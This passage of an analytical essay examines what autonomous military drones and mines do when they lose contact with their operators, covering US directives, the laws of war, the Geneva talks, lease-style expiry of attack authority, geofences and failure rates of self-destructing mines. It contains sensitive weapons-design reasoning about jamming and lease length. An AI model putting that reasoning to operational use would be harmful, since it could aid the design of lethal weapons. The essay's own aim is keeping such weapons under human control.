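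Navigation has also moved on board. The Ukrainian ministry's drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite pictures to navigate without GPS. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia is doing something similar with its Geran attack drones.

RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, judges that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace by the middle of the year, because a drone that needs no link to its operator is immune to jamming. However, an operator's order to recall the drone would have to get through the same jamming. Designers could keep a receiver on board just for recalls, but it would be least likely to work under heavy jamming, where these drones are most useful.

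### Keeping the link with a cable

Fibre-optic drones unwind a thin glass cable as they fly. The pilot's commands and the video travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can choose the target late or break off the attack. Fibre-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Other units may have a different mix.

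Jamming does not have to lead to autonomy. For short-range flights, a large force quickly adopted drones controlled through a cable, which keeps a person in charge. But the spool is heavy, the cable can snag or break, and a drone whose cable breaks needs a lost-link setting like any other. A cable is also impractical for a Hornet flying 200 kilometres. The link to a human operator is therefore surviving best on short flights, where orders have little time to become outdated, and weakening on long ones.

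### The planned American command

The United States intends to buy and use such weapons on a much larger scale. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The command will be responsible for drones, AI, and command and control systems, according to TechSpot's *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom* (2026). Congress still has to pass the necessary legislation.

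Neither Hegseth's reported remarks nor the command's approved mission addresses what its weapons should do without communications. The mission statement, quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, is about building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange". A one-page memo about deadlines would not be expected to contain link-loss rules, so the omission is weak evidence of what the command will eventually decide. The memo set deadlines of 4 December for sending implementation guidance to the forces and 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead the command. Until the command writes its own rules, the American policy that covers lost communications is the Pentagon's general directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09.

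## What do law and military policy require when a weapon cannot be recalled?

The laws of war require attackers to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, they must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty part of customary law, which binds every state.

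The duty would apply to the drone in the valley if a field hospital moved in among the launchers. It would not apply to the ceasefire, because a launcher is still a military target after the two governments sign. An older rule, Article 38 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, covers that case. It requires the parties to notify their troops of an armistice in good time, and fighting stops on notification or on a date they have fixed. Nobody can notify a drone that is out of contact, but negotiators who knew about it could set the ceasefire to begin at noon, when the drone's engagement authority runs out.

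### Is it unlawful to launch a weapon that nobody can call back?

One argument against such weapons is that they make the duty impossible to meet. If the commander hears about the hospital an hour after losing the link, it has become apparent that the attack is unlawful, but nobody can cancel it. The commander created this situation by launching the drone, so on this view a state that has promised to stop unlawful attacks may not use weapons it cannot stop. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, makes a related point. It takes "control" to cover both a mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm, and losing the link leaves the commander able to make only the judgement.

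The usual reply is that the duty to cancel an attack applies to people, and only while they can act. Nobody can recall an artillery shell or a Javelin missile either, and armies don't treat those as unlawful for that reason. The Red Cross's version of the customary rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel the attack, and a commander who has tried every channel has done that. Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. The commander must therefore consider hospitals before launch and decide whether to send this drone, for this long, into a valley where jamming is likely.

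The reply is probably a correct reading of existing law, but it is much more convincing for short flights than for long ones. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each hour that something protected moves in beside the target. Over the last 18 seconds of an attack drone's flight, the risk is about 1 in 10,000. Over a six-hour patrol it is about 11 percent, and over a week it is 97 percent. Article 57 sets no time limit on a flight, so whoever plans the attack has to judge how long is too long, and a court may review that judgement much later.

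Commanders might also deliberately give up the ability to recall a weapon, as the developer of the Bakhmut drones says his side did. If a receiver would have cost little, leaving it out looks like a failure to take a feasible precaution. But states generally understand "feasible" to allow for military considerations, and a commander could answer that an open receiver gives the enemy a way to send false orders. The rule is hard to enforce because that will sometimes be true.

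### The Pentagon's directive, 2012 and 2023

American policy is more specific than the treaty. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a drone whose operator picks each target. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon was not to select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected.

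A drone could therefore finish attacking a chosen target after losing contact, but losing contact could not give it new authority. The clause was one of the conditions for skipping a special review, and three senior officials could still approve a weapon that did not meet it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier text, has no such clause. These are the provisions that matter most for a weapon out of contact:

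| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses contact | It must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Weapon cannot keep within the limits | It ends the attack, or seeks operator input before continuing | It ends the attack, or obtains operator input before continuing |
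| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those defending crewed bases, or on board crewed platforms | Also those defending by network, or protecting uncrewed vehicles |
| Mines | Excluded | Excluded |

The limits on where and how long a weapon operates have to match what the commander and operator intend. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, and he annotated its successor. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he concludes that the Pentagon cannot now field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". Human Rights Watch criticises much of the rest of the policy but welcomes the area limit.

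The small change from "seek" to "obtain" could matter a lot. A drone that has lost its link can still seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but it can't obtain any. Under the 2023 wording, a drone that reaches its limits while out of contact can only stop. It is unclear whether the drafters meant anything by the new verb.

However, losing contact alone does not trigger this rule. If jamming cuts off the drone in the valley, it can keep hunting launchers for the rest of its six hours and still comply with the 2023 text, even if a ceasefire has begun. The text also does not specify whether "intentions" means what the commander wanted at launch or wants now. Engineers could implement only the first reading, because the drone cannot receive news of a change while it is cut off.

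The directive treats degraded communications and jamming as possible causes of a "failure", and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But under the 2023 definition, this means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not "never engaging targets". Designers can therefore satisfy the directive with a weapon that is not fail-safe.

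The looser rule for supervised weapons makes the communication link more important. Supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that an operator can stop, such as a ship's defences against incoming missiles. The 2012 exemption covered only weapons with people close enough to switch them off by hand if they malfunctioned. Scharre points out that the 2023 text drops this requirement. If the weapon is on an uncrewed boat and its operator is far away, the operator cannot stop it once the link is lost. By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but neither version specifies what the weapon should do when supervision fails.

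Both versions exclude mines, which nobody can recall and which may stay armed for years, though treaties cover some of them. They also exclude munitions that an operator steers by hand through a wire, which seems to rule out many fibre-optic drones, even though the cable can break.

### Why did the lost-link clause disappear?

There seems to be no public explanation for the missing clause. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the rewrite, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A Department of Defense article attributed the update to new technology, changes in the department's structure and a changed security environment, and said the core of the directive was unchanged. Scharre's annotations do not mention the missing clause, and *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) does not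 mention it either, treating the rewrite mainly as a clarification.

An unnamed Pentagon official did explain a related deletion to campaigners. The 2012 text required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 text shortened this passage. Human Rights Watch quotes the official as saying that "control" was removed "for technical accuracy", because people had asked how it differed from judgement. This doesn't explain the change to the lost-link clause, which never used the word.

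The most likely explanation is that the drafters thought the clause was redundant. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its makers do not intend it to operate autonomously in any mode. A drone programmed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs a review, as it would have in 2012.

Still, the old clause was stricter in one respect, because it concerned what the weapon would do, while the exemption now depends on what its makers intend. If a drone with guidance software like the pilot Mex's lost its link and selected one of three cars, that would have counted against its design under the 2012 text. Under the 2023 text, the manufacturer could answer that it never intended the drone to select one.

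Another possibility is that the Pentagon deleted the clause to make more room for weapons that keep fighting under jamming, but this would have gained it little because the 2012 text didn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. An article in War on the Rocks stresses that the current directive doesn't prohibit any either, and argues that autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" as the US military prepares to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

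### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text annually after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public policy.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which CSIS describes as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. Nobody can do either for a weapon that is out of contact. A strict reading would therefore rule out weapons that keep attacking after they lose their link, but the memorandum is meant to speed up military use of AI, so the Pentagon will probably count limits set before launch as a form of control. If so, the revised directive should make that explicit, because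 a time limit can end an attack without giving anyone a way to correct it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the revision could settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive lets an operator choose a "specific target group" instead of individual targets, but a whole class, such as any tank of a certain model, does not qualify. It is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for tanks that might have belonged to the formation.

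An operator with a working link could look at the new scene and choose again. If the link is lost, the drones either abort the attack or rely on software to classify which tanks count as part of the original formation. The 2012 clause favoured aborting, at least for tanks that the software could not match to that formation, while the 2023 text offers less guidance.

The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a human operator to be "in the loop". It allows autonomous weapons, which by definition need no operator once activated. Yet a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That claim is true only if being in the loop includes having launched the weapon earlier.

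Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is reasonable for weapons that miss or malfunction, but the military's interest in reliability does little to prevent a strike after a ceasefire, because a drone that carries out an outdated order is working reliably.

### The Senate's clauses on stopping a weapon

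Congress might write some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

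"Fail-safe" is an odd description of manual control, because manual control of a distant drone depends on a link that may fail. The clause could mean that a weapon must not attack once manual control is impossible, which would forbid many of the weapons now in use in Ukraine. It could also mean only that the controls must work while the weapon is in contact with its operator. The second reading is more likely, since the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

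The bill would also turn the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it by rewriting its own policy. The office in charge of testing would have to check that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, which should include those with jammers. The administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

A separate clause would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That would rule out an American version of Perimeter with no human crew, but it wouldn't stop a president from giving generals advance authority as Eisenhower did, because a human would still decide.

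None of this is law yet. NOTUS reported over the summer that the bill had not reached the Senate floor, and Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December.

### The talks in Geneva

International rules on autonomous weapons are further away. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 its expert group agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target a weapon can attack, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. This resembles the American directive of the same year. The list does not set a maximum duration or require a weapon that loses contact to be deactivated. According to Just Security, diplomats were still discussing a fuller draft, including its basic definitions, in 2025.

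The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before it opened, Travers wrote in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026) that states would discuss what could become the basis of a future instrument. The conference ran over into Saturday morning and failed to start treaty negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

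Human Rights Watch notes that the United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in these talks and prefers to speak of human judgement. A commander can exercise judgement entirely before launch, so a rule about judgement is compatible with a drone that nobody can reach for six hours, whereas a rule requiring human control throughout an attack might forbid it. By 2023 more than 70 countries wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, but the new instrument also needs consensus, so either the United States or Russia can block a requirement for human control.

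## How can authority expire without a recall signal?

If a commander grants a weapon authority only for a fixed time, that authority expires even when nobody can reach the weapon. The drone in the valley loses its permission to attack at noon, whether or not a message gets through. The American directive and the 2023 Geneva list both call for limits on time and area, but neither specifies how long authority should last, which is the hard part to decide. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s for the less dangerous problem of keeping copies of files up to date.

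### Leases and heartbeats

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, consider a network of workstations that fetch files from a central server. Each workstation keeps copies of the files it uses often, because asking the server every time is slow. The danger is that someone changes the original while a workstation is cut off, and the workstation goes on using the old version. Their solution is a lease, a grant of authority that ends by itself after a fixed period unless somebody renews it. It works like this:

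1. A workstation asks for a file, and the server sends it with a lease of, say, ten seconds.
2. For ten seconds the workstation may use its copy without asking again.
3. If somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder to approve.
4. If a leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change.
5. A workstation whose lease has run out must check with the server before it uses its copy again.

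A workstation's rights end on schedule whether it has crashed or lost its connection, so the server never has to determine why it has gone silent. A government could apply the same rule to a ceasefire. If no drone carries a lease longer than six hours and headquarters stops issuing leases at 06:00, by noon none of its drones has authority to attack, including those it has lost track of.

Leases also help a successor who has no records. A server that restarts after a crash may have lost its record of the leases it granted. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy, the server stores only the longest term it ever granted and, after restarting, waits that long before changing anything. An officer who takes over after a headquarters is bombed could do the same. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions had no term, so they would not have expired however long a successor waited.

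A heartbeat, the regular signal that shows a link is still up, can also renew a lease. In Gray and Cheriton's design, a server periodically broadcasts renewals for files that many workstations share, and it withdraws a lease by leaving that file out of the next broadcast. A headquarters could likewise cancel an attack by not sending a renewal, and jamming can't prevent that.

A lease only works if each renewal means that somebody still wants the attack. ArduPilot's heartbeat doesn't show that, because software sends it. A lease that a computer renews automatically is in practice an open-ended order. Whoever holds the authority at the time should therefore have to decide whether to renew permission to attack. Renewals shouldn't come too often, because an officer who has to press a button every two minutes will soon press it without thinking.

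### Revoking a certificate or letting it run out

Internet security involves the same choice between recall and expiry. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a trusted company that a certain cryptographic key belongs to that site. If a thief steals the key, the company can revoke the certificate, but the browser then has to check for the revocation, either in a list of revoked certificates or with the company's server. Browsers have often accepted a certificate when this check got no answer, because otherwise a fault at one company would make thousands of websites unreachable. A thief who can block the check can therefore keep using the stolen key until the certificate expires.

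The alternative is to issue certificates that last only days or weeks and have websites renew them automatically. A stolen six-day certificate expires within six days, so nobody needs to deliver a revocation. Under rules the industry adopted in 2025, the maximum lifetime falls in stages from 398 days to 47 days in 2029. The drawback of short lifetimes is that a website with a six-day certificate stops working if its issuer is unavailable for a week.

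Gray and Cheriton also found the weakness of revocation in a real file system, the later version of Carnegie Mellon's Andrew. It in effect granted leases that never expired and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If the connection failed, the change went ahead anyway and the workstation kept using its old copy. Andrew limited the damage by having workstations check with the server every ten minutes. An order that stands until someone recalls it fails in the same way, but a drone that has lost contact can't check in to limit the damage.

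### How long should a lease be?

Let *L* be the length of the lease and *v* the drone's speed. A drone that loses contact just after a renewal can act for at most *L*, and only within a distance *vL* of where it lost contact. At 50 kilometres an hour, that distance is 300 kilometres with a six-hour lease and 50 kilometres with a one-hour lease.

A shorter lease is safer, but it also runs out during harmless interruptions. If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour, so that most are short and a few are very long, the chance that an outage outlasts a lease of *L* hours is *e*^(−*L*).

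| Lease | Farthest distance at 50 km/h | Outages in which the lease lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12.5 km | 78% |
| 1 hour | 50 km | 37% |
| 3 hours | 150 km | 5% |
| 6 hours | 300 km | 0.25% |

A drone with a one-hour lease would have to stop fighting in more than a third of outages, which few commanders would accept. A three-hour lease would prevent most of those lapses. Extending it to six hours would prevent nearly all the rest, but it would double the time and distance over which a cancelled order stays dangerous. On these numbers, a lease of about three hours looks sensible.

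Real outages probably don't follow this pattern, because jamming lasts as long as the enemy wants it to. Suppose instead that nine outages in ten are glitches averaging ten minutes and the tenth is jamming that lasts all day. A one-hour lease would then lapse in 10.2 percent of outages and a six-hour lease in 10.0 percent. The extra five hours prevent almost no lapses during glitches, but they let the drone attack for five more hours under jamming. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether the order still stands.

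The commander makes two decisions when setting the length of the lease. The lease has to be long enough to outlast ordinary communication outages, which engineers can measure. Any time beyond that risks keeping an order in force after someone would want to cancel it, so the extra time should depend on how fast orders of that kind go out of date. A commander who knows that peace talks are under way should add less time.

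The computer scientists had an easier time choosing a lease length. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be if workstations asked every time. Total server load was then within 5 percent of the load under a never-ending lease, so there was little reason to want a longer one. A workstation that loses its lease also only has to wait a moment, whereas a drone that loses its authority may miss a launcher about to fire.

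### Boundaries and conditions

A geofence is a boundary stored in the system, and the system may not move or attack outside it. It limits distance directly, whereas a lease does so only because the drone's speed limits how far it can travel before the lease expires. With both, a drone that has lost contact may operate only in the valley and only before noon.

Choosing the size of the fence involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of the lease. Suppose the valley is 20 kilometres long and 5 wide, an area of 100 square kilometres. A launcher that leaves at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 40 kilometres away after an hour, and a circle of that radius covers about 5,000 square kilometres. A fence certain to contain the launcher would therefore cover fifty times the area of the valley and include every village nearby. A commander who limits the fence to the valley accepts that some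 launchers will escape.

An order can also end on any other event that the software can detect. Some conditions suit this much better than others:

| Condition | What the drone could check | What it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Until noon | Its clock | Very little, if the clock is sound |
| Only inside the valley | Its estimate of its own position | The position, once navigation degrades |
| Only launchers about to fire | Whether the missile is upright | A crew doing maintenance |
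| Until hostilities end | Recent explosions or gunfire nearby | A quiet day in a war, or a stray shell after a ceasefire |

The condition that matters most for the ceasefire is "until hostilities end", which no sensor can check and people also struggle to judge. *Evolving Legalities of Post-Conflict Mine Clearance*, an article on naval mines and the law, points out that many wars now stop with a ceasefire and never formally end, so a duty that begins "at the close of the war" has no obvious starting date. The Iranian president's order to stop attacking neighbours, unless attacks came from those countries, also left its recipients to decide whether the condition held.

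A lease avoids this problem by having people judge whether the war is still on. Somebody at headquarters knows whether it is, and renews the lease only if so. The drone then only has to check whether it received a renewal in the past hour, which is easy, though the information it relies on may be an hour old.

Authority must lapse by default unless it is renewed. An order to attack until word arrives that the war has ended remains in force if no word can get through. If the order instead permits attack only with a recent confirmation that the war continues, the authority expires once the last confirmation is too old. The two orders produce the same behavior while communications work, and a careless drafter could easily swap them.

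### Clocks and positions that drift

A lease relies on the clock that times it, and Gray and Cheriton noticed that clock errors are harmful in only one direction. If the holder's clock runs slow, the holder keeps using a lease that the issuer believes has ended. If the clock runs fast, the holder stops early and asks again, which only adds some messages. A weapon's timer should therefore err on the fast side.

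They also shorten the holder's term to allow for the message's travel time and for clock error. If *t* is the term granted, *d* the delay and *ε* the allowance for clock error, the holder's usable term is *t* − *d* − *ε*. A one-hour renewal that takes five minutes to pass through relays, with one minute allowed for clock error, gives a drone 54 minutes. Without the deduction, a slow relay would extend the term of every order that passed through it.

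An autonomous system needs at least a clock whose drift stays within a known bound, so that the issuer can send the lease as a duration. Ordinary quartz is good enough. A crystal with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than half a second in six hours, and by about two and a half minutes in 90 days. A restart is more dangerous, because if a drone loses power and its timer starts again from zero, the lease starts again too. Software that can't tell how long it was off should treat the lease as expired.

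Position is a harder problem. A drone that loses satellite navigation can estimate where it is by measuring its own acceleration and adding up the resulting movement, but small errors grow quickly. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is a thousandth of the force of gravity, the estimate is off by 18 metres after one minute and by about 1.8 kilometres after ten. After 12 minutes the error exceeds 2.5 kilometres, so a drone flying down the middle of the five-kilometre-wide valley can no longer reliably determine whether it is inside.

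Better sensors slow the growth of position error, and so do cameras that match the ground with stored pictures, which some Ukrainian drones use. But every method has some error, and the fence should shrink inwards by that amount. When the drone can no longer be sure it is inside the valley, its permission to attack should lapse. An enemy may also interfere with the signals that supply time and position, so readings that disagree should count against permission to attack, whatever the cause.

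### Mines that switch themselves off

Navies faced this problem long before drones, because a contact mine has no communication link to its owner. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, governments wanted to limit the danger from drifting mines, and in 1907 they agreed on Hague Convention VIII. In the State Department's published text, Article 1 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after whoever laid them loses control of them. This is in effect a one-hour lease that starts when control is lost. In a current of 4 kilometres an hour, a compliant mine can drift about 4 kilometres before it becomes harmless.

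The convention sets no such limit for anchored mines. They must become harmless if they break loose, but a mine that stays on its mooring may remain dangerous for years. Instead, the convention obliges warring states to do their utmost to remove their mines when the war ends. An anchored mine's authority therefore lasts until hostilities end, and people have to end it by removing the mine.

According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's history, the rule has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, which excludes the many modern mines that respond to a ship's sound or magnetic field.

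Land mines have more exact rules. Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996 under the same convention as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, covers anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery, and others laid outside marked areas. Its technical annex, reprinted in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, requires at least 90 percent of activated mines to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that switches it off, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

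If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be intact after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120. The back-up must therefore disable 990 of the 1,000 that the first mechanism missed. American mines do this with a battery that runs flat, which is a good design because it doesn't depend on a timer or a detonator working. But a disabled mine still contains explosive, so somebody eventually has to collect it.

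### Do they switch off in practice?

The best field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how they work. Soldiers set each mine's life to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. After landing, the mine tests its own circuits, and about one in 200 fails and explodes immediately. The others explode after 80 to 100 percent of the set time, so a four-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes, which is safer than going off late.

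The Pentagon put the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, which would have left about 12 unexploded mines. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977. That is 1.7 percent of all the mines used, without counting any in the other six sectors or in Iraq.

The Pentagon disputed this, complaining of factual inaccuracies and speculation. The contractor's count is questionable because it includes 746 mines of one artillery-fired type, and the Pentagon had reported firing only 432 of them. Without that type, the count is still 1,231, about a hundred times as many as expected. The contractor may have misidentified other mines, or American forces may have used more than they recorded, but the error would have to be very large for the official rate to be right. The Army's own 1998 field manual put the share of mines that fail to self-destruct at 2 to 5 percent, which is closer to the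 contractor's findings.

| Basis | Failure to self-destruct | Left out of 10,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's stated reliability | 0.01% | 1 |
| Mines found in one Kuwaiti sector | At least 1.7% | At least 170 |
| Army field manual | 2–5% | 200–500 |
| Treaty limit after 30 days | 10% | 1,000 |

The treaty's 30-day limit is so loose that even the worst of the American figures would meet it. These leftover mines were not necessarily all live, because some may never have armed and others had flat batteries. But GAO interviewed disposal workers who believed they had seen such mines explode on their own more than a year after the war.

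The Pentagon's confidence came from a proving ground, where testers had set off almost 67,000 mines over 14 years and found none live afterwards. In Kuwait, the mines were exposed to heat and shifting sand. Designers of expiry timers for drones should expect a similar difference between the test range and the field. A drone's timer might be more reliable than a mine's because it is mostly software and doesn't have to survive hitting the ground, but a fault in it would probably affect every copy.

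### The mines in the Strait of Hormuz

When Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, nobody outside Iran knew whether the mines would expire. In March, American officials estimated that about a dozen were in the water, according to WDEF's *U.S. forces identified at least 10 mines in Strait of Hormuz*. The Revolutionary Guards' navy laid more in the week of 23 April, according to Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026).

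Iran may not have known where its mines were. The Week's *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines* (2026) cites an April New York Times report in which American officials said that Iran had not tracked the mines systematically and that some had drifted. Many later articles repeat that one report, and the officials' government was at war with Iran. The Tribune's *Did Iran forget the mines it planted in Strait of Hormuz*, however, mentions maps of safer passages that semi-official Iranian media published. Both accounts could be true, since mapping safe lanes requires only a rough idea of where the mines are.

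Estimates of the number of mines varied just as much. In June the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, estimated that there were about 80 in the old shipping lanes, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026). An interim peace deal that month made Iran responsible for removing them, but American forces announced the clearance on 28 August, after four and a half months of work. *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites an Axios report that American officials counted 11 real mines among more than 200 suspicious objects. If that count is right, about 95 percent of the objects the searchers had to examine were harmless.

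The other mines may never have existed, or they may lie outside the two routes the Americans cleared. Kazianis (2026), in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, notes that a British maritime centre still charted a mined area that day. Iran's deputy foreign minister had said three days earlier that only Iran knew where the mines were. He may have been bluffing, since a mined strait gives Iran leverage whether or not Iran knows where the mines are.

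Less is known about the mines' lifetimes than about their positions. Sutton (2026), in *Guide To Iran’s Naval Mines*, describes types that wait several days before arming themselves and can let a set number of ships pass before exploding. He gives no lifetimes, and no other public account seems to either. According to Janes, the American commander said his forces had cleared mines "laid months ago", which shows that the mines were still in the water but not that they still worked.

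A known lifetime would have helped. If every mine had switched itself off after 30 days, those laid in late April would have expired by late May, three months before the Americans finished. At the failure rate the Army manual gives for land mines, between two and four of 80 mines would have stayed active. Shipowners would still have wanted a search, but only for those few.

Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* cites the one-hour rule of 1907 among the obligations that Iran ignored. The rule fits these mines poorly because it concerns unanchored mines that explode on contact, whereas American officials identified one of the types in the strait as the Maham 3, which is moored and detects ships by sound. The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) lists Persia, as Iran was then called, as a signatory, but signing alone did not bind a state. Amended Protocol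 II doesn't apply to anti-ship mines at sea either. The charge that Iran failed to keep track of its mines or warn shipping properly is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the mines explode.

Iran also probably didn't want its mines to expire. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reported on 21 November that the Guards were boasting daily of ships hitting mines, and that naval experts were sceptical. Expiry protects against weapons staying active longer than their owner wants, but it does little when the owner wants others to believe the danger continues. A shipowner frightened by a mine that may not exist won't be reassured by an expiry date that only Iran can check.

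### What should happen when time runs out?

Permission to attack should end first, whatever else the weapon does. Designers then have to decide what becomes of the weapon itself.

| Action | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm and stay | Needs no navigation, and a renewal can restore its use | Someone picks up a device full of explosive |
| Return | The army gets it back | It needs fuel, a reliable position and a safe way past its own air defences |
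| Self-destruct | Leaves little to capture | The blast may hurt someone, and a faulty timer destroys good weapons |

A reusable drone should usually return to base, so its lease has to allow for the trip back. A drone with six hours of fuel that flies directly away from base at 50 kilometres an hour has to turn back after three hours, at 150 kilometres, even if its lease has time left. A one-way attack drone can't land properly, so its commander should choose an empty place for it to come down beforehand.

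Self-destruction is an unsupervised explosion, even if it looks like the cleanest way for authority to end. It may be acceptable over open desert but not above a town. It also makes the area dangerous to enter near the deadline. According to GAO, American disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching air-dropped mines with a maximum life of 15 days.

The simplest way to keep an attack from outlasting the lease is to bar the weapon from starting one it cannot finish in time. If the final dive takes 18 seconds, permission to begin it should end 18 seconds before the lease does. Otherwise, a weapon still diving when the lease ends must either continue without authority or swerve at the last moment towards something nobody has checked.

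### Can the enemy just jam the link and wait?

One objection to authority that expires on its own is that an enemy can jam the link until it does. If the lease lasts an hour, the enemy can jam for an hour and then drive its launchers out safely. A shorter lease makes this easier because the enemy doesn't have to jam for as long.

A drone whose authority is leased for a fixed term is less vulnerable to jamming than one that stops the moment it loses contact, because the enemy has to keep its launchers hidden and the jammer running for the whole term. Jammers emit radio signals, so running one for hours gives the drone's operators time to find it. But jammers can be cheap and numerous, and an army that loses one can switch on another.

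A better answer is to send another drone. Each one takes off with a fresh lease and the latest orders, which the jammer would block if headquarters sent them by radio. After a ceasefire, headquarters stops sending drones, and the last lease runs out by itself. Leaving aside travel time, keeping one armed drone over the valley for a day takes four drones with six-hour leases or 24 with one-hour leases. An army using over a hundred Hornets a day might commit that many drones to an important valley, but not to every one.

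The commander can also give each drone a lease of random length. If leases range from three to six hours, the enemy has to wait six hours to be sure a drone's authority has expired, though the average lease is only four and a half. The government can keep the maximum secret during the fighting and reveal it when it signs a ceasefire.

Different permissions could also expire at different times. The drone might lose its general permission to hunt launchers after an hour but keep, for six hours, permission to attack one that raises its missile to fire. After an hour of jamming, the enemy could then move its launchers but couldn't prepare to fire them without risking attack. This also has a drawback, since after a ceasefire the drone could attack a crew that was only raising a missile for maintenance.

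The objection still holds where nobody can send a replacement and a missed attack would be disastrous. Nuclear deterrence is the clearest case. If a submarine commander's authority to retaliate ended after 30 days of silence, an enemy able to cut off communications would know which day to attack. The authority would have to outlast the patrol, and by then the government that granted it might have left office.

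## How can a weapon tell a genuine countermand from a forged one?

A lease expires on its own, but a commander who wants to stop an attack sooner has to send a countermand, and the enemy can send false ones. Cryptography can show that a message came from someone who holds a particular secret key and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that this person is still entitled to command.

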